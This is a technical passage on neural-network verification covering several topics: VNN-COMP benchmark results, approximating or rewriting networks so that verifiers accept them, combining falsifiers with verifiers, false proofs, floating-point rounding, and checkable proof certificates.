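Splitting ReLU neurons accounts for nearly all of the gain in these transformers, which also contain products, divisions and exponentials. In the first row, splitting only the ReLU neurons raises the number of proofs from 1 to 47, and splitting the other operations too raises it to 49. The other networks also gained only one or two proofs from this extra splitting, and the power-grid benchmark showed the same pattern. These results are therefore not strong evidence for splitting smooth functions. They are also a poor guide to how well GenBaB would do on a transformer that uses GELU in place of ReLU, since it has no ReLU neurons to split.

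Splitting helped less on LSTMs, which have no ReLU neurons. On a handwritten-digit LSTM from the work that introduced PROVER, a verifier for recurrent networks, splitting raised the number of proofs from 82 to 84 out of 100. On two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, it raised the number from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14.

The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP comes from the same line of work. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce its design for 2025. Each of its two small networks has 100 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem:

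| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| ε during training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Patch size strongly affects the amount of work. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the first network divides it into 4 patches and the second into 16. Each attention head computes a score, which is a sum of products, for every patch paired with every patch, including itself. That makes 16 scores per head in the first network and 256 in the second. A language model in which every token can attend to every other would need about a million scores per head for 1,000 tokens.

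The benchmark's proposers discarded images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, as well as images for which a simple bound could prove the property. Tools therefore score almost entirely by proving properties. The benchmark is difficult more because of the networks' operations than because of their size.

More teams now attempt this benchmark. In 2025, only two of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, declared that they would enter all benchmarks, including this one. According to the participants' own lists in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, eight of the 13 tools entered it: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and the newcomers ACT, n2v, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. The lists don't show how many problems each tool solved. n2v is the Python successor to NNV and shares NNV's probabilistic mode. The 2026 tool descriptions mention no newer method than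 GenBaB for choosing splits on smooth functions, and α,β-CROWN still uses GenBaB. The main progress that year was that more tools accepted such networks.

### A count that was too high

Smooth functions give a verifier more ways to go wrong, and at least one published result appears to be wrong. Shi and colleagues compared several verifiers on the same 100 images, using a sigmoid network for handwritten digits with nine layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.015. PGD showed that at most 92 images could be robust, but Wu and colleagues, who extended Marabou to sigmoid networks in 2022, had reported proving 96 robust.

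If both experiments used the same network, images and ε, at least four of those proofs are false. Shi and colleagues took the figure of 96 from the published paper instead of rerunning the method, so a difference in the set-up could also explain the conflict. They conclude that the result is probably not fully valid and cite a later study that reported the same problem. On the three other sigmoid networks in the comparison, the method's counts were below the limit set by PGD.

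The other verifiers proved between 38 and 62 of the images robust. Splitting did not help, and α,β-CROWN proved 62 with or without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were already too loose, possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness. Neither PGD nor any of these verifiers could settle the remaining 30 images. A verifier that claimed 90 proofs would have been just as far ahead of the other tools, and PGD could not have exposed any false proofs among them.

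The competition has few tests that would catch such an error. Its vision-transformer benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answers "holds" there will rarely conflict with a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed to catch false proofs, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. But its 2026 networks use only ReLU activations, so it can't reveal a faulty tangent line for sigmoid or a faulty plane for a product.

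## Changing the network so that a tool accepts it

Even with methods such as GenBaB, a user may have a network N that no available tool accepts. The remaining option is to change N into a network N′ that a verifier does accept. How far the verifier's result for N′ also applies to N depends on how closely the two networks agree.

| Change | How N′ relates to N | Does a proof carry back? | Does a counterexample carry back? |
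|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rewriting | Same output for every input | Yes | Yes |
| Approximation with error at most e | Outputs never differ by more than e | Yes, if the proved limit is stricter by e | Yes, if it breaks the limit by more than e |
| One-sided approximation | N′ is never below N | Yes, for an upper limit | Only if N fails on it too |
| Retraining | Similar on average | No | Only if N fails on it too |
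| Choosing the functions before training | N′ is the only network | Not needed | Not needed |

As long as both networks take the same kind of input, a user can test any counterexample by running N on it.

### Rewriting an operation exactly

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, note that ReLUs can encode max-pooling. For two values, one way is

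max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

A network can compute the maximum of two values with a ReLU, using the formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). If b is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds 0. Max pooling over a two-by-two window uses the formula three times, once for each of two pairs of values and once for the two results. If a tool requires every value to pass through a ReLU, the first a in the formula can be written as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

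Batch normalisation merges into the layer before it, so it needs no new neurons. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2u + 1, and normalisation then subtracts 5, divides by 2, multiplies by 3 and adds 1. The result is 3u − 5, so a single neuron with weight 3 and bias −5 can replace both steps.

Some smooth functions also convert exactly into others. For example, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so a user can turn a tanh network into a sigmoid network by moving the 2s and the −1 into the neighbouring weights and biases. This helps when a tool accepts sigmoid but not tanh, as Marabou did in König's comparison. Removing a final softmax changes the outputs but not their order, so it does not affect local robustness.

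Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, automated seven such simplifications. Their tool merges batch normalisation into a preceding convolution or matrix layer, and deletes operations that do nothing, such as joining a list with only one member. Of the 247 combinations of 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks, 68 worked without help and 166 worked with DNNV. Rewriting the network doesn't account for all of this gain, because DNNV also translates file formats and reduces properties. In 24 combinations, the network contained an activation function that the verifier did not support, and DNNV could not fix this.

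An exact rewrite can still make a proof harder to find. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, their maximum is at most 1. When max(a, b) is rewritten as a + ReLU(b − a), the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(b − a) above by (b − a + 1)/2, which raises the upper bound on the maximum to 1.5. The verifier then has to split a neuron to recover the bound of 1. Merged weights also need rounding, so the original and rewritten networks can differ in the last digits, which matters if a property holds only narrowly.

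*Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019) describes NNSimplify, a tool that uses a verifier to find ways to simplify a network. This works only if the verifier already accepts the original network.

### Approximating with a known error

A sigmoid has no exact equivalent made of ReLUs, but a user can approximate it and bound the error. If N and N′ differ by at most e for every input in the region, then

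N(x) ≤ N′(x) + e

so a proof that N′(x) ≤ c − e also proves that N(x) ≤ c. In the other direction, an input with N′(x) > c + e must violate the limit in N. If the highest output of N′ lies between c − e and c + e, the approximation settles nothing by itself. For a classifier whose scores each have an error of up to e, the winning class has to lead by more than 2e, because its own score may be too high and a rival's too low.

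Take the sigmoid version of the small network, N(x) = σ(x) + σ(1 − x) for x from −1 to 2, and the property N(x) ≤ 1.30. If straight pieces replace each sigmoid with an error of at most 0.01, the two errors add up to e = 0.02, and it is enough to prove N′(x) ≤ 1.28. Three pieces will do:

s(z) = 0.27 + 0.23 · ReLU(z + 1) + 0.005 · ReLU(z) − 0.085 · ReLU(z − 1)

The slope of s is 0.23 from −1 to 0, 0.235 from 0 to 1, and 0.15 from 1 to 2. On each piece, the largest error is either at an end or where the sigmoid has the same slope as the line. The largest error at these points is just under 0.008, which is within the allowance. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) derives formulas for such errors for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, so a program doesn't have to estimate them by sampling.

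For x from 0 to 1, the highest output of N′(x) = s(x) + s(1 − x) is 1.235. This is below 1.28, so the original property holds. With e = 0.02, this approximation proves any upper limit on N(x) of 1.255 or more. It can't prove N(x) ≤ 1.25, which is also true because the maximum of N is 1.245.

The error shrinks with the square of the width of a piece, so using ten times as many pieces reduces it to about a hundredth. But every extra corner adds a ReLU that the verifier may have to split. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) rejects bounds made of several segments because they would drastically reduce the size of network that a verifier can handle.

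The formula for s is also valid only between −1 and 2. At z = 4 it gives 1.185, whereas the sigmoid gives 0.982. The user therefore has to bound every pre-activation before choosing the pieces. A verifier that accepts sigmoid handles these steps automatically, so approximating by hand makes sense only for a function that no available tool accepts.

### How the error grows with depth

In the small network the errors simply add up, because it has one hidden layer and output weights of 1. In a deeper network, each layer multiplies the error that reaches it by its weights and then adds a new one. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the largest possible error obeys

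new error = 0.25 · S · old error + η

where S is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of the layer, and η is the error of one replaced sigmoid. With η = 0.01, this gives:

| Hidden layer | S = 2 | S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 1.56 |

With S = 2 the error never exceeds 0.02, however deep the network is. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of average size 0.2 has S = 20, and by the fourth layer the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless because a sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1. These bounds assume the worst case, in which all the errors add up. The real error will usually be much smaller, but a proof can only use the bound.

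Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, ran into this problem with a different approximation. They shrink a ReLU network by merging neurons that give similar outputs on a set of sample inputs. The verifier DeepPoly then checks the smaller network, and a further calculation widens its bounds to allow for the merging. They tried this on 200 images of handwritten digits, with a network of six layers of 300 neurons:

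| Neurons removed | Images proved robust for the original | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

In the last row, DeepPoly proved 196 images robust on the smaller network, but the allowance for error had become so large that none of those proofs applied to the original network. A user who looked only at the smaller network would have seen almost no difference from the original.

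The error bound must also hold over the whole region. Ashok and colleagues measure how far merged neurons differ on a finite set of inputs, and their theorem about the error covers only those inputs. In the ReLU version of the small network, for example, both hidden neurons output 0.5 at x = 0.5. If that is the only sample, merging them turns N(x) into 2 · ReLU(x) with no apparent error. For x from −1 to 0.6, the merged network never exceeds 1.2, but the original outputs 2 at x = −1. The theorem for transferring proofs from the merged network to the original over a region uses the same measured distances, so as printed it doesn't rule out such a case.

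### Approximations that err on one side

Elboher and colleagues build a smaller network, N′, whose output is never below that of the original network, N. Any upper bound on the output of N′ therefore also holds for N, so they don't have to measure the error.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two neurons, ReLU(2u + v) and ReLU(u + 3v), where u and v are never negative. A single neuron that takes the larger weight for each input, ReLU(2u + 3v), is at least as large as either, so replacing the pair with twice this neuron never lowers the output. This works only if increasing a neuron's value raises the output. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies, according to the signs of its outgoing weights and whether increasing its value raises or lowers the output. This split doesn't change the network's output. They then merge only copies of the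 same kind. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

At u = 1 and v = 0, the two original neurons add up to 3 and the merged version gives 4. With a limit of 3.5, this input is a counterexample for N′ but not for N. The method then undoes some of the merging and repeats the check. On the ACAS Xu networks, the method made Marabou significantly faster in most cases.

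Albarghouthi describes approximating the sigmoid with boxes that contain its curve. If the input z lies between 0 and 1, for instance, the encoding allows any output between 0.5 and 0.731. A property proved for the approximation therefore also holds for the original network, but a counterexample may be spurious.

### Retraining a simpler network

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool that makes much larger changes to a network but doesn't guarantee that the result is equivalent to the original. The user lists layers to drop or shrink, and residual blocks whose skip connections should be removed. R4V adjusts the neighbouring layers so that their sizes still match. It then trains the new network by knowledge distillation, which brings its outputs closer to the original's on the same images. This took about 11 hours per network.

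They applied R4V to DroNet and to DAVE-2, which steers a car. A typical property was that small changes to a test image keep the steering angle within 10 degrees of a target. There were 10 properties for DAVE-2 and 20 for DroNet:

| Network and verifier | Original | Main change | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Reluplex | Not supported | No convolutional layers | 10 proved |
| DroNet, ERAN | Not supported | One residual block instead of three, without its shortcut | 8 proved, 12 reported false |
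| DAVE-2, Neurify | 10 unknown | Five fewer layers | 10 proved |
| DroNet, Planet | 20 unfinished | One residual block, images of 10 × 10 pixels | 1 proved, 2 false, 17 unfinished |

The 12 "false" answers from ERAN are doubtful. For steering, Shriver and colleagues compared ERAN's bounds with the permitted range. Those bounds can be wider than the range of the network's real outputs, so bounds that extend beyond the permitted range would normally mean "unknown".

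The first row shows that changing a network to allow such a proof can make it less accurate. The DAVE-2 network without convolutional layers had a mean squared error of 0.062 relative to the original. If the angles are in radians, the two networks typically differed by about 14 degrees, which is more than the 10 degrees that the properties allow. A version with only 11 neurons had the same error, so the retrained network may have learned very little. A network that always steered almost straight ahead would satisfy any of these properties whose target angle is close to zero.

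Shriver and colleagues then looked for a better compromise. They wanted a relative error below 0.01 and an answer from Neurify within three hours for every property:

| Layers dropped from DAVE-2 | Neurons | Relative error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
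| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |

Removing two fully connected layers eliminated only 1.5 percent of the neurons but changed ten answers from unknown to proved. Removing two convolutional layers eliminated more neurons and helped less, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to which layers to drop. Of the 16 retrained versions, 3 met both requirements.

Even an error of 0.003 is an average and doesn't bound the difference on any one image. If the two networks agreed on 99 percent of images and differed by 31 degrees on the rest, the error would be about 0.003. In principle a verifier could prove a bound on the difference, but only if it accepted the original network, in which case there would be less reason to retrain. A falsifier needs only to run both networks and follow gradients, so it can search for the input on which they differ most. The largest difference it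 finds is a lower bound on e, but the search doesn't show how much larger e might be.

Shriver and colleagues intend the new network to replace the old one. The ten proofs then still apply to the network in use, and the relative error matters only for how well it drives. If the original network stays in the car, the proofs don't guarantee anything about it.

### Altered networks in the competition

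Several VNN-COMP benchmarks contain a simplified part. The proposers' descriptions, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce for 2025, make it possible to say what a proof is about:

| Benchmark | Usual component | Replacement | Subject of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | A quadrotor's equations of motion | A shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them | The controller in the learned world |
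| ViT | Layer normalisation, many layers and attention heads | Batch normalisation, few layers and heads | The small transformer |
| YOLO | The main image-processing network of YOLOv2 | A much smaller network | The small detector's raw outputs |
| NN4Sys learned index | A tree of networks with a switch | One larger network | The larger network's predictions |

LSNC-ReLU concerns a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the quadrotor is from its resting state and should fall as the quadrotor moves. Suppose the learned equations predict the next position and speed with an error of at most e, and V changes by at most K per unit of distance. The real V after one step is then at most K · e higher than predicted. A proof that V always falls by more than K · e under the learned equations would show that it also falls under the original ones, except close to the resting state, where V is too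 small to fall that far. The proposers' description gives no value for e, so a proof applies only to the learned equations.

In the vision transformers, batch normalisation replaces layer normalisation but does not approximate it. Layer normalisation turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), whereas batch normalisation gives different results for the two. These transformers used batch normalisation from the start of training, so a proof holds for them, but it does not extend to a transformer with layer normalisation.

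The YOLO network produces five candidate boxes for each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if at least one of these 845 boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A proof of the property therefore doesn't rule out additional false detections, even in the small network.

For the learned index, a verifier could in principle keep the tree and treat each choice of the switch as a separate case, as a falsifier can. The benchmark uses a single network instead, and a bound on that network's prediction error does not bound the tree's error.

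The taxiing benchmark, LinearizeNN, supplies the error bound that the others lack. It approximates a controller with a set of linear models, each for its own region, and verifiers must prove that the network stays within a stated margin of each model. If all these proofs succeed, anything that holds for the linear models with the margin included also holds for the network. But the network itself includes an image generator, with two state variables and two further inputs, that replaces the camera, so the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

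Altering benchmarks in this way is useful because tool developers learn little from a network that none of their tools can load, and a small transformer lets them test bounds for softmax and products before they attempt a large one. However, a solved benchmark should not be treated as evidence about the deployed system that inspired it.

### Choosing verifiable functions before training

A designer who knows that a network will need a proof can choose ReLU instead of GELU, or batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, before training. Every proof then applies to the network that goes into use. This requirement may reduce accuracy, but it is reasonable, because engineers in other fields also choose designs partly for being possible to inspect.

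Training can also make proofs easier. Interval-bound training passes the permitted input region through the network as intervals and penalises wide output bounds. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* uses more precise sets instead of intervals. The CORA team's competition benchmark contains ReLU networks of the same design, trained conventionally and by each of these methods, and sets short time limits to encourage fast verification.

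It is too late to choose the activation functions of a large model that is already in use, but a designer can still put a small, verifiable network in front of it. The safeNLP proposal suggests that a verified classifier could screen the inputs to a larger language system. The larger model would remain unverified.

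## Running both kinds of tool and reading their answers

Once a tool accepts the network and the property, the user has to decide which methods to run and for how long. A violation, a proof, a timeout and a failed search each support a different conclusion, and even a proof can be wrong.

### Search, then bounds, then branching

It makes sense to run the fastest methods first. A gradient search often takes only seconds, and if it finds a violation, the property is false and the verifier doesn't need to run. If it finds none, a single pass of fast bounds may prove the property. That pass also identifies the stable neurons, so it must come before the verifier splits the others. Branching comes last because its running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

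Two small ReLU networks from earlier sections, N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) and H(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1), show each stage settling a different property. In both, x runs from −1 to 2:

| Property | Output the search reaches | Bound without splitting | Bound after one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(x) ≤ 1.5 | 1.75, so it fails | – | – |
| N(x) ≤ 2.5 | 2 | 2, so it holds | – |
| H(x) ≤ 1.2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1, so it holds |

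Users should fix the time limit for each stage before the first run. If they extend it only for properties they hope to prove, the number of proofs will depend partly on how long they chose to wait. In VNN-COMP, each benchmark's proposers set the limits in advance, such as 20 seconds for a safeNLP problem.

Many verifiers, including NNV and SuperSimple, now search for a violation before they try to prove the property. NeuralSAT appears to do the same, judging by the running times Kaulen and colleagues list for each problem. On safeNLP it usually took about 6 seconds to report a violation and 8 or 9 to report a proof, including 5.9 seconds in each case to start the program.

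A good verifier can also be a good falsifier. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN reported the most violations (1,082) and the most proofs (1,493), and no other tool reported more violations on any of the 16 benchmarks. However, 647 of the violations and 433 of the proofs came from the small safeNLP networks, so the totals are weaker evidence about large networks. All 124 problems that α,β-CROWN left unanswered involved image classifiers.

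A separate falsifier is still worth running if no verifier can load the network, as happened in the DNNF experiment, or if the verifier's own search is short.

### Replaying a violation

Users should replay a reported counterexample on the deployed network, with the deployed software and hardware, and check both conditions of the original property, because a counterexample to a reduced property or an altered network may fail this check.

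The input must also be one that the system can receive. Image files usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 1/255, a pixel can take at most three of these values, but a gradient search can also choose values between them and may end at an image that no such file can contain. The user should round the pixels to permitted values and run the network again.

Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. Counterexamples that exceed the limit by a wide margin are less sensitive to rounding, so continuing the search briefly after the first violation helps.

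Even a violation that recurs everywhere it is replayed may only show that the property is a poor one. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) criticise earlier work for often ignoring whether a domain expert would consider a counterexample genuine.

### Using the results of a timeout

A timeout leaves the property undecided, but the run may still have produced useful numbers. If a verifier stopped after the first bound on H, the user would know that the highest output lies between 1, which the search reached, and 1.33, the bound. This would prove H(x) ≤ 1.34 but not H(x) ≤ 1.2. The best output found and the last valid bound are therefore worth keeping.

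Any percentage of properties that hold should also account for timeouts. On a benchmark of 200 problems from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, α,β-CROWN proved 137 properties, found violations of 38 and left 25 undecided. If all its answers are right, between 68.5 and 81 percent of the properties hold. Leaving out the undecided problems would give 78 percent, but that assumes the hard problems resemble the others.

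An incomplete tool may return "unknown" without timing out. If it has finished all its work, more time will not help.

### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a property holds, and SobolBox's results show how misleading it can be to assume so. In the regular track in 2025, the tool answered "holds" 1,177 times based on sampling. For 437 of those answers, or 37 percent, other tools found counterexamples that the organisers accepted under the more lenient of two rules.

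The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property exactly when the organisers rerun it. The lenient rule lets it miss by up to 0.000001, to allow for rounding differences between machines. A "holds" answer earns 10 points unless another tool supplies an accepted counterexample, in which case it costs 150 points. The choice of rule had a large effect on SobolBox's results for safeNLP:

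| SobolBox on safeNLP | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds", counted as correct | 795 | 413 |
| "Holds", penalised | 21 | 403 |
| Violations, counted as correct | 215 | 215 |
| Points | 6,950 | −54,170 |

SobolBox gave the same 816 "holds" answers in both columns. The columns differ because 382 of those answers conflicted only with counterexamples that narrowly failed the strict check.

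The higher error count is much closer to the truth. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 properties and reported violations of the other 647. Four other tools reported between 636 and 647 violations. If α,β-CROWN's answers are right, at least 383 of SobolBox's "holds" answers are wrong.

The strict scores contradict one another. SobolBox gets credit for 795 correct "holds" answers and α,β-CROWN for 647 correct violations, a total of 1,442 on 1,080 problems, so at least 362 problems count as both holding and violated. Each tool also has the same number of credited violations under both rules, so tools evidently kept their credit when a counterexample failed the strict check. Kaulen and colleagues do not explain this, and the tools would have lost that credit under their own rule for disagreements. The 1,082 violations credited to α,β-CROWN probably include many that did not replay exactly.

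The tolerance can also be unfair to a tool that proves a property, because it accepts counterexamples that miss the limit by less than 0.000001, even though these do not break the property. PyRAT lost credit for two proofs about an indoor-robot classifier only because of this tolerance. Those proofs may be wrong, or the properties may hold by a tiny margin.

NNV's ranking changed even more. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it reported that 190 of 200 properties held. It ranked first under the strict rule but last with the tolerance, because 19 of these answers were then penalized. Its probabilistic mode for large networks may explain the errors, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say which mode it used.

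### Proofs from a faulty verifier

Sampling was not the only source of wrong "holds" answers. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench so that all 50 of its properties in 2025 were false. Any "holds" answer there is a mistake, whether or not another tool submits a counterexample:

| Tool | Violations | "Holds" | Points, zero tolerance | Points, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
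| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Under the strict rule, CORA earned all its points from wrong answers. The proposers say that such answers likely indicate a bug. The network contains only common layers and ReLU, so unusual operations did not cause the errors. α,β-CROWN's perfect result is less informative because its own team designed the benchmark. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools against the correct answers for problems where these are known in advance.

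Most verification problems have no known answer, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless a search finds a counterexample to it, as PGD did for the claim that 96 images were robust.

Users can run a similar test on their own network. If a search has reached an output of 1, they can run the verifier on the property that the output never exceeds 0.99. If it returns "holds", either the verifier has a bug or the user has written the property incorrectly. The test takes little effort, but passing it doesn't show that the verifier is sound on other properties.

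A second verifier is more likely to expose a bug in the first if the two don't share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both. PyRAT would be a more independent check on either of them.

If two verifiers disagree, developers can use DelBugV to simplify the network while preserving the disagreement, which makes the bug easier to find. Elsaleh and Katz tried it on four verifiers suspected of errors in the 2021 competition, and it shrank the networks by 96.8 percent on average.

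### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can prove a property that the deployed network violates. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or if the computer subtracts before adding the 1. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs the network processes together.

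Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate actual verification results. For an already trained network, they found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds enclose the real-number output. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that these bounds can still miss the output the network produces when it runs. It describes handwritten-digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments. One classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly on a GPU in batches of ten, but only 0.11 percent one at a time. The paper reports four such tests of eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every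 configuration failed at least two. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the real-number network does not have the hidden behaviour.

An attacker would have to plant such behaviour. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little and mainly affects properties that hold by a small margin. The user can treat the deployed network as an approximation with error at most e and prove a limit that is stricter by e, as with the approximations in the last section.

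A standard result in numerical analysis gives such an error bound for one neuron. If the neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about 0.006, whatever the order of the additions. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 4, which covers both possible results. The bound assumes 32-bit precision at every step, and it grows from layer to layer, so it can become too large for a proof to succeed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses guarantees for networks run in floating-point arithmetic.

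Proofs are more reliable for networks that compute with integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number grows too large for its format. However, the rounding steps in these networks remove the gradient, which makes violations harder for gradient-based falsifiers to find.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a much simpler program to check, so the user needs to trust only the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving a verifier correct is usually impractical because verifiers are large and optimised for speed.

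For a ReLU network, the proof is a tree of splits with a contradiction at the end of every branch. Suppose the property is N(x) ≤ 2.5. On the branch where x is negative, N(x) = 1 − x, so a counterexample would need x ≤ −1.5. The input region requires −x ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so the branch contains no counterexample.

The verifier records a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 and 1. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the x terms cancel and that the resulting inequality is impossible. It also confirms that the branches cover every case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

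*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. Its checker was a C++ program, which could contain bugs or rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore reimplements the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves the mathematics behind the checker.

The main practical obstacle to producing proofs is their size. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof may need a contradiction for each of millions of branches. A method that always produced proofs of polynomial size would show that NP equals coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open problem, so such a method may not exist. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that only a handful of attempts have produced proofs and that these tend to be extremely large, and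 it looks for ways to shrink them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes unfinished work that uses CORA to simplify the network and Marabou to produce the proof.

Checking one contradiction takes little work. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker does not round. It also proves that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities (two in the example above). According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. That paper makes no claims about performance.

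Marabou's proofs cover several piecewise-linear activation functions, but they derive contradictions from linear inequalities, so a sigmoid or GELU network would need further proof that the linear bounds on each curve are valid. A checked proof guards against bugs in the verifier, but it applies to the network computed in exact real arithmetic, so the user needs a separate margin for rounding in the deployed network. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

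### Reporting a check

Other people can interpret or repeat a check only if they know exactly what the user ran. The entries below are enough for most purposes. The example is invented and concerns a network like DroNet:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Network version | steering-v3.onnx, with the file's checksum |
| Operations altered | Final sigmoid removed from the collision output, with its limit changed from 0.1 to −2.197 |
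| Property | If the collision probability is at most 0.1, steering stays between −5° and 5° |
| Region | Every pixel within 1/255 of its value in each of 200 listed images |
| Tools | PGD with 20 starts of 100 steps, then α,β-CROWN, with versions and settings |
| Time | 10 seconds of search and 290 seconds of proof per image on a named GPU, fixed in advance |
| Answer | 150 proved, 12 violated and replayed on the drone's computer, 38 timed out |
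| Arithmetic assumed | Real numbers in the proofs, with a margin of 0.01° for 32-bit rounding and the calculation behind that margin |

Retraining the network or exporting it again usually changes the checksum, and the old answers may no longer apply. Moving the same file to different hardware doesn't change the checksum but can still invalidate the last entry.
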